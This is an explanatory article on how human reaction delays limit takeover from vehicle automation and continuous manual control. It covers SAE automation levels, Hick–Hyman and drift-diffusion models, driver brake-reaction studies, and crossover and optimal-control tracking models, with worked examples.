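# Human reaction delays and takeover time when automation hands back control

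## What is an option that comes too late to use?

Many automated systems do most of a job but need a person to take over when the system reaches its limits. Aircraft autopilots work this way, as do many cars that can steer and brake themselves. The person has to act in time, but people need time to notice a change, work out what it is and respond. Psychologists, control engineers and traffic researchers study these delays because they determine how much a person with the authority to act can still achieve.

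Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) while the driver reads a magazine. A stopped lorry blocks the lane 180 metres ahead, the automation cannot get round it, and a chime sounds. At this speed, the car will reach the lorry in six seconds.

In those six seconds, the driver has to hear the chime, recognise what it means, look up from the page, find the lorry and see that it is standing still. Then they have to choose between braking and changing lanes, and to change lanes they need to know whether the next lane is free. They also have to drop the magazine, get their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedal, and brake or steer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide the process into much the same stages: perceiving the signal, processing it, selecting a response, bringing hands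 and feet back to the controls, and acting. The stages can overlap, since a hand can start towards the wheel while the eyes are still searching the road, but the car travels 30 metres every second.

### Time required and time available

The transfer of control from the car to the driver is a handoff. The chime is a takeover request, an automated system's signal for a person to resume control. The six seconds are the time budget, which runs from the takeover request until the system reaches its limit or a collision occurs. Reading the magazine is a non-driving task, meaning anything the driver does while the car drives itself.

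Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. If there is no request, it runs from the critical event itself, such as the car in front braking. The takeover buffer is the time budget minus the takeover time. If the budget is six seconds and the driver first turns the wheel four seconds after the request, the takeover time is four seconds and the buffer is two.

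An international standard, ISO 21959, ends takeover time at the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) describes two readings of that phrase. Some researchers stop measuring at the first visible sign that the driver is physically back, such as hands on the wheel or the press of a button. Others wait for the first meaningful steering or braking, usually defined as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. The paper adopts the second reading, which is also what "a deliberate control input" means here. The choice can change the measured time considerably, because drivers can put their hands back on the wheel out of habit before they have seen the lorry.

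Throughout the six seconds the driver may brake or steer as they please. The pedals work, the wheel works, and nobody has taken away the driver's right to use them. Braking and changing lanes are therefore nominal options, meaning actions that a person has the authority and the controls to take, whether or not there is time for them. A usable option is a nominal option that the person can complete within the time available. The condition that separates the two is simple:

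time required ≤ time available

Time required is how long the person needs to notice, decide and complete the action. Time available is how long the situation allows.

Suppose this driver's takeover time is four seconds and a lane change takes another three. The driver needs seven seconds but has only six, so the lane change is not a usable option, even though the driver took the wheel with two seconds to spare. The takeover time must be shorter than the time budget, and the manoeuvre must also fit into the remaining buffer.

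Braking is easier to calculate in metres, since a car that slows down also takes longer to arrive. A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a, which is 75 metres for firm braking at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s. With a takeover time of four seconds, the car has only 60 of its 180 metres left when braking starts, so it hits the lorry at about 13 m/s (48 km/h). With a takeover time of 3.5 seconds, it would have stopped at the lorry's bumper.

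So the driver who needed four seconds could no longer stop or change lanes, but could still cut the impact speed by more than half. Whether there is still time to act depends on the action and on the kind of limit the automation has met. Zhang and colleagues give missing lane markings as another example of a system limit. If faded markings had been the problem, the driver would only have had to keep the car in its lane, and four seconds would have left time to spare.

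### Level 2 and Level 3

Whether the person reading the magazine is using the car properly or neglecting it depends on the kind of automation the car has. The usual terms for these kinds come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. Its levels run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the system can drive wherever and whenever a person reasonably could.

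A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road. The driver must supervise it at all times and step in when needed, even if nothing prompts them.

A Level 3 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and the driver does not have to watch it. The driver must be ready to take over on request, and the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

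SAE International's revised edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has plainer one-line descriptions of the levels, which are explicitly not the definitions. They still distinguish Level 2, where the human supervises continually, from Level 3, where the human drives after an alert or an evident malfunction.

The two levels pose different timing problems. At Level 2 there may be no takeover request at all. The time available to respond starts running when the event begins, and drivers have to notice the event themselves, so responding in time depends on whether they were watching. Even when there is a warning, it may leave no time to respond. SAE International gives the example of a Level 1 system that only steers. If its camera fails, the warning message appears at the same moment as the system switches off.

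A driver at Level 3 should get a request to take over with some seconds' warning, but they start out less ready to act. They may be reading, with their hands full and their thoughts elsewhere. The standard expects them to be receptive, which it distinguishes from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm. A person can become aware of an alarm without having kept watch over it. The driver is also supposed to respond to some problems without a request, such as a burst tyre, which they should notice when the car pulls to one side.

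In SAE International's table of roles, the Level 2 driver takes over the entire driving task "immediately" whenever required, while the Level 3 driver responds "in a timely manner". "Immediately" is a reasonable way to describe a duty, but no human can react without delay. The standard assigns roles according to the system's design, and a person keeps a role even when they fail to perform it. Someone asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is therefore still its "fallback-ready user" under the standard.

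A sleeping driver has a working brake pedal and full authority to press it, but while they stay asleep, braking is an option in name only, however long the time budget. This is a reason to be wary of the phrase "the driver has control", which SAE International discourages because "control" has separate technical, legal and popular meanings. It can mean a person's authority over the car or what they are actually doing with it.

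### Three delays that are easy to confuse

The terms in this field make it easy to confuse different kinds of delay. Liang and colleagues point out that researchers use "takeover time", "reaction time" and "response time" inconsistently, so what one study calls takeover time another calls takeover reaction time. These terms cover three delays that differ in cause and size.

Reaction time is the time between a signal and the start of an attentive person's response. For a driver watching the car in front, it runs from when that car's brake lights come on to when the driver starts moving to brake. The delay comes from the eyes, nerves and muscles, and from choosing what to do. It occurs once for each signal and lasts a fraction of a second in simple cases.

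A driver steering round a bend continually sees the car drifting, corrects it, sees the effect and corrects again. Each correction responds to an error that is slightly out of date. Engineers combine all the lags of eye, brain and arm into an effective time delay, τ (the Greek letter tau), so that the movement of the wheel at time t depends on what the driver saw at time t − τ. Like the reaction time to a single signal, this delay is a fraction of a second, but it is present for as long as the person steers, and it limits how fast a disturbance they can counter. A driver who corrects hard on out-of-date information can make a swerve worse, even with both hands on the wheel and their full attention on the road.

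The third delay is the time a disengaged person needs to return to driving, measured as takeover time. It begins with something like a reaction to the chime. The driver spends most of the remaining time on things an attentive driver has already done, such as checking the traffic and moving a foot near the pedal. Takeover typically takes seconds, though measured times vary widely with what the driver was doing and the situation on the road.

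Confusing one of these delays with another can make a calculation badly wrong. If the reading driver needed only half a second, as an alert one might, the car would travel 15 metres before braking began and stop 90 metres short of the lorry. With the four seconds assumed above, it hits the lorry at 48 km/h. The delays also have different remedies. A more noticeable chime might bring the reader back sooner, but it would not shorten τ once they were steering.

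### Why an assistant has to allow for delay

Any assistant that decides what to do itself and what to leave to a person needs to estimate these delays. The car is a limited example, since its software determines when the chime sounds and whether the car slows down in the meantime.

Suppose the designers gave the software a model of a driver who reacts instantly. Such a driver could stop the car within 75 metres, so the software could hold the speed at 30 m/s, give no warning until 2.5 seconds before the lorry, and still count a full stop among the driver's options. The real driver needs four seconds to notice, decide and reach for the controls, so would not have that option.

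This mistake matters because the assistant acts on the count. An assistant built to respect a person's choices may well hold back to keep those choices open. If it assumes the person can react faster than they really can, holding back uses up the time they needed to choose. The same problem can occur outside cars. If a software agent gives its user ten seconds to cancel a payment, a user who is in the next room cannot use that option.

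An assistant that allows for the driver's delay can sometimes keep an option usable. SAE International describes a Level 3 system that responds to a failed sensor by requesting a takeover and then reducing speed for several seconds while the driver gets ready. In the lorry example, if the car brakes gently at 2 m/s² from the moment of the chime, then after four seconds it is down to 22 m/s with 76 metres left. The driver reacts no faster than before but can now stop, because firm braking from that speed takes about 40 metres. They can also change lanes instead, because covering 76 metres at 22 m/s takes nearly three and a half seconds.

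The four seconds were an assumption, and a real assistant would not know the figure. Liang and colleagues observe that researchers can measure takeover time after a takeover, but anyone who wants to fit a time budget to the driver has to predict it. At best, an assistant has a response model in advance, which is a probability distribution over when, and whether, a person responds to a signal. Each option then has some probability of being usable. Assuming that a person responds instantly is equivalent to using a response model with all of its probability at zero seconds. Measures of a person's influence that rest on this assumption, such as empowerment (the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the later state of the world), can be too high.

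## How quickly can an attentive person react to a signal?

Someone waiting for a light to come on, with a finger already on the only button, can respond in about a quarter of a second. A driver who is watching the road usually takes more than a second to start braking for something unexpected, because the driver has far more to work out first.

### The stages of a reaction

An attentive driver goes through much the same stages as one taking over from automation, but without having to get back to the controls first. Green's *Driver Reaction Time* describes how a driver responds when a pedestrian appears in front of the car. The driver detects a shape, identifies it as a person in the car's path, chooses a response and moves a foot to the brake.

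A stopwatch records only when this sequence starts and ends. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed timing the stages in between by subtracting the reaction times of tasks that differ by one stage. A simple reaction task has one light and one key. A go/no-go task has several lights, but the person responds to only one, so they have to tell the lights apart. In a choice task every light has its own key, so the person has to tell the lights apart and choose a key.

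Suppose these tasks take someone 220, 270 and 340 milliseconds (ms) respectively. By subtraction, telling the lights apart takes 50 ms and choosing a key takes 70 ms. Detection and movement account for the other 220 ms.

Donders's method assumes that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful. People can prepare a movement before the light comes on if they know which key they will press, but not if they have to choose. Some of the 70 ms may therefore be time spent preparing the movement. The go/no-go task also requires a decision about whether to respond. Researchers still use Donders's tasks, but the resulting stage times are rough.

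Simple reaction times differ somewhat between the senses. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, healthy people had a median reaction time of 250 ms to a visual signal and 209 ms to a sound. *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load* reported medians of 329 ms for a small electrical pulse on the skin and 360 ms for a visual signal. The two visual medians differ by 110 ms, more than the senses differ in either experiment, so it would be unwise to rank the senses by comparing figures from different laboratories. The order can also change with the task. In *Causality in the Association between P300 and Alpha Event-Related Desynchronization*, people who had to respond only to target signals reacted faster to sight than to sound or touch.

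For a driver these differences are small. At 30 m/s, a car covers 1.2 metres in 40 ms.

### Choosing among several responses

Increasing the number of possible signals slows people down more than changing which sense receives them. In 1885 the German researcher Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and raise the finger that matched a numeral, with Arabic numerals for the right hand and Roman numerals for the left. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, the psychologist William Hick later found that, in both Merkel's data and his own, the reaction time for N equally likely signals was close to α log(N + 1), where α is a fitted constant. Hick added the 1 because the person also has to allow for the possibility that no signal has come yet. By this formula, ten alternatives take about three and a half times as long as one, since log 11 / log 2 ≈ 3.5.

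The more common version today, the Hick–Hyman law, separates out the part of the reaction that does not depend on the number of alternatives:

reaction time = a + b log₂ N

Here *a* is the time for sensing and moving, and *b* is the extra time for each doubling of the alternatives. *Proximal procrastination of saccades* reports that people took 37 ms longer on average to start looking at one of two competing targets than at a single target. Since log₂ 1 is 0 and log₂ 2 is 1, *b* is 37 ms for these eye movements. If the law held at the same rate, four targets would add 74 ms and eight would add 111 ms, but the experiment tested no more than two. *b* is likely to be larger for unfamiliar keys, because people have had a lifetime's practice at looking at things.

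Ray Hyman, for whom the law is also named, varied how probable each signal was. A rare signal carries more information than a common one (a signal with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits), and Hyman found that reaction times increased with this information. This is one reason to expect drivers to react slowly to events they hardly ever meet.

Psychologists still dispute why the law holds. Hick thought of the person as a communication channel with a limited capacity. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming's objection that the theorem behind this idea depends on coding many signals together, whereas people in these experiments answer them one at a time. Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. With fewer alternatives, each one comes up more often and more recently, so it is fresher in memory. *The contribution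 of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* (van 't Wout, 2017) held frequency and recency constant for some of the signals, and the effect shrank by about two-thirds for those signals. It did not disappear, so the number of alternatives also seems to matter in itself.

### When a second signal follows closely

When a second signal arrives soon after the first and needs a different response, people respond more slowly to the second, an effect called the psychological refractory period. This delay grows as the gap between the signals shrinks. The first response usually takes about as long as it would if the first signal came alone.

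*The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* describes the usual explanation, which is a bottleneck in choosing responses. People can perceive one signal while still moving in response to another, but they choose responses one at a time. Suppose that perceiving a signal takes 100 ms, choosing a response takes 150 ms and moving takes 100 ms, so that each task alone takes 350 ms. If the second signal comes 50 ms after the first, the person has perceived it by 150 ms, measured from the first signal, but is busy choosing the first response until 250 ms. The second response therefore comes at 500 ms, which is 450 ms after its signal and 100 ms later than if the task were done alone. With a gap of 150 ms or more between the signals, there would be no delay.

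*Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts the view that the bottleneck is built into the brain with accounts in which people do the tasks one at a time as a strategy. The delay occurs in practice either way. In Green's example, a driver who swerves left and then has to swerve right makes the second swerve more slowly because of the first.

### Why the same person is sometimes fast and sometimes slow

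The same person's reaction time to the same signal varies from one occasion to the next. Evidence-accumulation models explain this variation by treating a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. In the best-known of them, the drift-diffusion model, the person is deciding between two options, and a quantity y records which option the evidence favours so far. *Semantic influences on object detection* gives the basic equation:

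dy = v dt + dn

In each short interval dt, the evidence y moves by v dt on average, where v is the drift rate. The drift rate is higher for clearer signals. The term dn is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of s² dt. The person responds when y reaches a threshold, which is +h for one option and −h for the other. If the noise carries y to the wrong threshold, they make an error. The full reaction time also includes the time for sensing and moving, which does not depend on the threshold.

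The model predicts that reaction times will bunch together at the fast end and have a long tail of slow ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 units of evidence and the drift rate is 2 units per second, so that without noise the decision takes 0.4 seconds. If noise raises the average rate to 3, the decision takes 0.27 seconds, which is 0.13 seconds faster. If noise lowers the rate to 1, the decision takes 0.8 seconds, which is 0.4 seconds slower. A drop in the rate therefore adds more time than an equal rise saves. This makes the average reaction time a poor guide to whether a person will act in time, because someone who is fast enough on average can still be too slow fairly often.

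The model also accounts for the trade-off between speed and accuracy. For a person who starts midway between the thresholds, it has these standard solutions:

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^(2vh/s²))

mean decision time = (h/v) tanh(vh/s²)

With v = 2, s = 1 and h = 0.8, the mean decision time is 369 ms and the person is wrong 4% of the time. Halving the threshold h to 0.4 cuts the mean time to 133 ms but raises the error rate to 17%, because the noise has less time to average out. A driver who demands less evidence can brake sooner but will sometimes brake for a shadow.

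In the model, a person who expects a particular signal can start closer to the threshold for responding to it. They then need less evidence to respond when the signal comes, but are also more likely to respond when it has not.

### From the laboratory to the road

In 2000 Marc Green published a review of studies that timed drivers from the appearance of a signal until they touched the brake. He concluded that expectation affected reaction time most. *Driver Reaction Time*, his later summary, splits the times as follows, with distances given for a car at 30 m/s.

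| What the driver faces | Perceiving and deciding | Moving the foot | Total | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected: the driver knows they may well have to brake | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 21 m |
| Unexpected: a common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead | just over 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.25 s | 38 m |
| Surprise: something unusual, such as a pedestrian crossing from the side | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.5 s | 45 m |

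Almost all of the difference is in the time taken to perceive and decide. Even the longest of these times would be short enough for the driver in the example to stop before reaching the lorry 180 metres ahead. An attentive driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would stop in 120 metres.

In the same year, the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala objected that figures like these leave out urgency. According to *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016), he pointed to evidence that drivers can brake a second or less after a highly unexpected event if a collision is close enough. Green has since criticized how people use his review. He now writes that a standard reaction time "cannot and does not exist", and that the review gives the wrong impression.

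Part of the problem is deciding when to start the clock. Green, in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*, gives the example of a driver who sees a tollbooth a mile ahead. The driver has no need to brake at once and might wait half a minute, but it would be absurd to call that delay a reaction time. Drivers who see brake lights some way ahead may also be waiting to see whether they need to brake.

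Markkula and colleagues tested this idea on recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. They measured reaction time from when the vehicle ahead was visibly looming, which they defined as its image growing by at least 20% per second in the driver's view. At that threshold, a collision is about five seconds away if the closing speed stays the same. In 142 of the events they could analyse, the vehicle was already looming at least this much when the driver looked back at the road. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second, and the average was 0.42 seconds. In another 122 events, the driver was already looking ahead when the looming reached the threshold. Two-thirds of these drivers began braking within the next second, and 16% had already begun.

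On this account, many reactions to brake lights that look slow are quick reactions to something that happens later. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that the data leave out drivers who braked early enough to avoid even a near-crash. Still, the finding explains how Green and Summala could both have evidence on their side. A calculation can use either way of timing, as long as the time available and the time required start at the same moment. Counting the 0.42 seconds from the brake lights would make drivers look much faster than they are.

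### Drivers who did not know a test was coming

Reactions to surprise are hard to measure because people in an experiment tend to be on their guard. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection* describes a test meant to avoid this. The drivers used their own cars and believed they were judging the quality of the road. As they drove at about 64 km/h on a stretch closed to other traffic, a large yellow crash barrel rolled out from behind some brush 61 metres ahead. It appeared to be heading into the road, but hidden chains would stop it at the edge. At that speed, the drivers would reach it in about 3.4 seconds.

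Equipment faults, weather and other problems left usable results for 116 of the 253 drivers. Of these, 43% braked and swerved, 36% only swerved, 8% only braked and 13% did neither. The researchers could measure braking reaction times for 56 drivers. The mean was 1.51 seconds, very close to Green's figure for surprise, and the median was 1.44 seconds. Of the 56, 85% braked within 1.91 seconds, and the slowest took 2.54 seconds. Drivers over 65 were not significantly slower than those aged 20 to 40.

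At 64 km/h, a car braking firmly at 6 m/s² takes about 27 metres to stop. If the barrel had really blocked the lane, the average driver would have stopped about 7 metres short of it, the driver who reacted in 1.91 seconds would have needed nearly all of the 61 metres, and the slowest would have hit the barrel.

The times also cover only the drivers who braked. About half never did, though most of those steered away. In two versions of the experiment that the researchers had meant to be equivalent, 75% and 38% of drivers braked, and the researchers could not explain the difference. So the experiment gives a fairly good idea of how long braking takes once a driver decides to brake, but a poor idea of how likely drivers are to brake.

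Reaction time also depends on where the hazard appears. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object. The Federal Highway Administration report suggests that its times were longer than those in other road studies because the barrel came from the side, where drivers would take longer to find it. Drivers could also steer round it, and those who made a more noticeable swerve braked about a quarter of a second later than the rest.

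### What practice and warning can shorten

Practice mainly reduces the time needed to choose a response. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which well-trained people reacted equally fast however many alternatives there were, so the term b log₂ N had effectively dropped out. Practice also speeds up movement, according to Green. But people have to practice the same response to the same signal many times, and road emergencies are rare and varied. Green notes that most drivers have made few sudden stops, if any, especially at high speed.

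Hesitation between bad options is also harder to train away. When a lorry blocks the whole road, with a ditch on one side and oncoming traffic on the other, a driver may hesitate for a long time or never respond. Even a driver who knows how to brake and how to steer still has to decide which to do.

A warning can shorten a driver's reaction time by making an event expected. Going by Green's figures, this could save up to 0.8 seconds, or 24 metres at 30 m/s. That is the best case, because a driver who hears a chime knows that something is wrong but may not know what or where. The driver also has to react to the chime, so it must come early enough to leave time for both reactions. A warning that requires a separate response, such as pressing a button to silence it, could even delay braking because of the refractory period.

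Even with practice and warning, a driver needs some minimum time to sense a signal and move. Having the hands or feet already in place shortens the delay. Green reports that steering reactions are 0.15 to 0.3 seconds faster than braking, assuming the hands are already on the wheel. Poor visibility can add more time than practice, warning and positioning save. For unexpected obstacles, the National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025) gives a perception-reaction time of 1.6 seconds in good visibility and five seconds or more in poor visibility. Green estimates that the brakes take about another 0.3 seconds to engage once the foot is on the pedal, however alert the driver is.

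## How does delay limit control by continuous feedback?

After reacting to a hazard and taking the wheel, a driver still has to keep the car on course. Their effective time delay, τ, limits how strongly they can correct errors without making them worse.

Engineers study the problem with a task called compensatory tracking. A person watches a marker on a screen and moves a stick to keep it on a fixed line. The screen shows only the error, which is the marker's distance from the line. A random-looking signal keeps pushing the marker away, so the person cannot learn a pattern and predict the next push.

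### How a late correction can enlarge an error

Suppose the stick sets the marker's speed, much as a steering wheel sets how fast a car's heading changes. For every millimetre of error they see, the person moves the marker back at 8 mm per second. Their delay is 0.25 seconds. If the marker suddenly jumps 10 mm to the right of the line, this is what happens:

- **0 to 0.25 s:** The person has not yet responded, so the marker stays where it is.
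- **0.25 to 0.5 s:** The person responds to an error of 10 mm, and the marker moves left at 80 mm per second. It reaches the line at 0.375 s, but the person is still responding to what they saw at 0.125 s, so they keep it moving. By 0.5 s it is 10 mm to the left.
- **0.5 to 0.625 s:** The person responds to the shrinking error and eases off, but the marker keeps moving left. It stops 15 mm from the line, further away than it started.

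The next correction is just as late and moves the marker about 21 mm to the right. Each swing is wider than the last, even though the person always moves the stick in the direction that looks correct.

A gentler correction avoids this. At 4 mm per second for each millimetre of error, the marker reaches the line at 0.5 s, overshoots by 5 mm and then settles. At about 1.5 mm per second for each millimetre, it does not overshoot. The delay is the same in all three cases, but with a gentler correction the marker moves less before the person sees the result.

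### The crossover model

McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, describe a person and a machine together by a single formula, known as the crossover model:

Y_p Y_c ≈ ω_c e^(−τs) / s

Y_p is the person's response to the error, and Y_c is the machine's response to the person. Their product is the movement an error would produce if that movement did not then change the error. The symbol s lets engineers treat differential equations as algebra. Dividing by s adds up a signal over time, and multiplying by e^(−τs) delays it by τ seconds. The crossover frequency ω_c measures how strongly the person and machine correct errors. It was 8 radians per second in the first example and 4 in the second (a full cycle is 2π radians).

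The response to an error that swings from side to side as a sine wave shows where control becomes unstable. If the error has frequency ω, the formula implies a correction ω_c/ω times as large. The correction is therefore larger than the error below the crossover frequency ω_c, equal to it at ω_c, and smaller above it.

The correction also lags behind the error. Adding up over time puts it a quarter of a cycle behind, which is π/2 radians, and the delay puts it a further ωτ behind. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, or π radians, the error has changed sign by the time the correction arrives, so the correction pushes the marker the wrong way. When this happens at ω_c, each swing produces another of the same size. The phase margin is the amount by which the lag at ω_c falls short of half a cycle:

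phase margin = π − (π/2 + ω_c τ) = π/2 − ω_c τ

The margin is zero when ω_c = π/(2τ). With a delay of 0.25 seconds, this is about 6.3 radians per second, or one cycle per second, so the marker swung ever wider at 8 radians per second and settled at 4.

A person working close to this limit would make the marker oscillate for a long time after every disturbance, so keeping some margin is safer. A margin of 45 degrees (π/4 radians) requires ω_c = π/(4τ), about 3.1 radians per second, or half a cycle per second.

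This also limits which disturbances a person can counter. McRuer and Krendel give an approximation for a disturbance with its power spread evenly over all frequencies up to ω_i:

mean squared error / mean squared disturbance ≈ (1/3)(ω_i/ω_c)²

When ω_c is 3.1 radians per second, a disturbance with frequencies up to 1 radian per second leaves a typical error 18% as large as the disturbance. Doubling the frequency range doubles the error to about 37%. The approximation fails for still faster disturbances, and stronger corrections can then increase the error. McRuer and Krendel report that operators correct less strongly in these conditions, which lowers their crossover frequency.

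### How people adapt to the machine

Before the Second World War, two researchers quoted by McRuer and Krendel warned that pilots' adaptability made it almost impossible to describe their control mathematically. A law that described a pilot in one aircraft might not describe the same pilot in another. The crossover model avoids this problem by describing the combined response of person and machine, which stays much the same because people adapt to the machine they are controlling.

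McRuer and Krendel show this with recordings of a professional instructor pilot, who watched the error on a cathode-ray screen and held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. To estimate the delay, they slid the traces of the error and the stick movements over each other until the two traces matched as closely as possible.

| What the stick set | What the stick movements followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
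| The marker's position | The error added up over time | 0.18 s (an untrained person) |
| The marker's speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| The marker's speed, with errors that also grew by themselves | The error itself | 0.07 s |
| The marker's acceleration | How fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

When the stick set the acceleration, the pilot had to anticipate where the marker was going by responding to how fast the error was changing. This took about three times as long as responding to the error itself.

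These delays came from matching traces by eye, mostly for one person. Later experiments measured the response at each frequency and gave similar results. When the stick set speed, the delay was typically 0.18 seconds and the crossover frequency 4.75 radians per second. When the stick set acceleration, they were typically 0.33 seconds and 3.25 radians per second. The formula above gives phase margins of about 41 and 29 degrees, so people kept a smaller stability margin in the harder task.

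People also adjust to how strongly a machine responds. According to McRuer and Krendel, if the same stick movement starts to produce twice the effect, the operator learns to move the stick half as far, and the crossover frequency ω_c stays the same. This takes some experience with the machine, and until the operator has adjusted, ω_c is twice its previous value and may exceed the stability limit.

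A person's delay also varies with the task. McRuer and Krendel found that it falls by about 0.08 seconds for each radian per second added to the disturbance's frequency range, mainly because people tense their muscles more when the marker moves faster. Tohidi and Yildiz (2022), in *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, used a joystick, a laptop and a fairly slow target, with frequencies up to 1.5 radians per second. They combined their operators' mean delay of 0.3 seconds with a crossover frequency of 4.5 radians per second estimated from older experiments, which leaves a phase margin of only 13 degrees. This result is sensitive to which experiments supply the two numbers, because people adjust their delay and crossover frequency together.

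### When the error grows by itself

In some machines an error grows unless the person corrects it. McRuer and Krendel give the heading of an oversteering car above a critical speed as an example. Suppose the error x grows at a rate λ, and the person applies a correction proportional to what they saw τ seconds ago:

rate of change of x(t) = λ x(t) − k x(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of the correction, which must exceed λ or the error will outgrow it. If it does, there is again a frequency ω_c at which the correction and the error are equal in size. For this machine the phase margin is:

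phase margin = arctan(ω_c/λ) − ω_c τ

The arctangent of a positive number is smaller than the number itself, so the margin is less than ω_c/λ − ω_c τ, which equals (ω_c/λ)(1 − λτ). When λτ is 1 or more, the margin is therefore negative at any correction strength, and proportional control alone cannot stabilize the error.

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a person cannot control an error that grows faster than 4 per second, which means doubling every 0.17 seconds (ln 2/4). Control becomes difficult well before that limit because the range of workable correction strengths, k, narrows. At a growth rate of 2 per second, k can be anything from 2 to about 5. At 3.6 per second, it has to lie between 3.6 and 4.2, so a person who corrects slightly too weakly or too strongly loses control.

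Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966) turned this limit into a test in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*. A person tries to keep an unstable marker under control while the machine raises the growth rate until they lose it. Jex and colleagues found that the growth rate at which people lose control depends mainly on their effective time delay. By the simple formula, losing control at 4 per second implies a delay of about 0.25 seconds, and at 3.3 per second about 0.3 seconds.

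The critical task is useful because the person has little freedom in how to do it. In ordinary tracking, a tired person might correct more gently and accept larger errors, which would make it hard to tell tiredness from a change of strategy. McRuer and Krendel mention researchers who used the critical task to study the effects of alcohol, amphetamine, fatigue, heat, noise and enforced bed rest.

A person can raise the limit by anticipating. Responding to the error plus T times its speed increases the phase margin by up to ω_c T. But T has to stay below 1/λ, or the corrections to the fastest errors will be larger than the errors themselves. At best, this moves the limit from λτ = 1 to λτ = 2, so a person with a 0.25-second delay could in theory control errors that double every 0.09 seconds.

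But anticipation may lengthen the delay. The instructor pilot's delay was 0.14 seconds when responding to the error and 0.43 seconds when responding to how fast the error was changing. With these figures, anticipation would lower the limit from 1/0.14 ≈ 7 per second to 2/0.43 ≈ 5 per second. The delay rose only to 0.16 seconds when the pilot controlled a machine that responded with a lag, which required milder anticipation.

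### Predicting the present from old information

A person who understands the machine can predict the effect of their actions, as well as respond to the error and its speed. In the first example, the marker overshot because the person kept responding to an error of 10 mm after they had corrected it. Someone who kept track of their stick movements could work out when the marker had reached the line and stop it there without waiting to see it arrive.

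This is the idea behind the optimal control model of Kleinman, Baron and Levison. In Kleinman, Baron and Levison (1971), in *A control theoretic approach to manned-vehicle systems analysis*, the human operator behaves as well as possible given their physical and perceptual limits. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the sequence:

1. The operator sees the display after a delay and with some random noise.
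2. An estimator, called a Kalman filter, combines what they see with what they expected to see, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.
3. A predictor carries this old estimate forward to the present, using the operator's knowledge of the machine and of their own recent control movements.
4. The operator chooses a control movement based on the prediction, and the muscles add some noise of their own.

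"As well as possible" means minimizing J = ∫(Au² + Be²) dt, where u is the control effort, e is the error, and the weights A and B represent how much the operator minds each. An operator who cares more about smooth movement has a larger A and tolerates larger errors. *Modified Optimal Control Pilot Model for Computer-Aided Design and Analysis* (Davidson and Schmidt, 1992) adds a term for how quickly the operator moves the control.

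Prediction overcomes only some of the effects of delay. If the operator had a perfect model of the machine and nothing disturbed the machine, the delay would cause no instability. But the operator cannot predict a gust of wind from their own movements. A gust that pushes a car sideways at half a metre per second moves it 12.5 cm before a driver with a 0.25-second delay can begin to respond.

Prediction also magnifies misjudgements when uncorrected errors grow. If errors grow exponentially at rate λ, an operator predicting τ seconds ahead must multiply the observed error by e^(λτ) and then allow for the corrections made since. At λτ = 1, a misjudgement of 1 mm becomes 2.7 mm, and at λτ = 2 it becomes 7.4 mm. An operator with perfect eyesight could exceed the limits for simpler kinds of control, but a real operator's misjudgements soon become too large for this as λτ increases.

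There is some evidence that people make such predictions. Scibilia, Pedrocchi and Fortuna (2022), in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction*, cite experiments in which people could estimate where their hand was without seeing it, even when an outside force disturbed it. They also describe a theory that the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, holds two internal models. One predicts what a movement will feel and look like. The other delays a copy of the prediction so the brain can compare it with the sensations when they arrive.

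In a rival theory, the brain sets a resting position for the limb, and the muscles pull the limb towards it like springs. Because springy muscles resist a disturbance at once, the brain may not need to predict as much. However, Scibilia and colleagues report that muscle stiffness is fairly low during practised movements and cannot by itself keep a person standing upright. These findings favour the internal models, at least for those tasks, but they do not show that the brain carries out the calculations in the optimal control model.

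### Do people correct continuously?

The crossover and optimal control models both treat the operator as correcting continuously. The psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in the 1940s that people instead make a series of separate corrections. On this view, called intermittent control, a person looks at the error, plans a short movement and completes it before responding to anything new.

The refractory period is one argument that people steer in a series of separate responses rather than continuously. If people choose one response at a time when they answer separate signals, they may do the same when they steer. McRuer and Krendel's recordings lend some support. When the stick set the marker's acceleration, operators moved the stick in something like pulses, holding it towards either side for more of the time than a smooth controller would. But their movements were smoother when the stick set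 the marker's speed. Pulses also do not prove that operators stopped attending to new errors in between.

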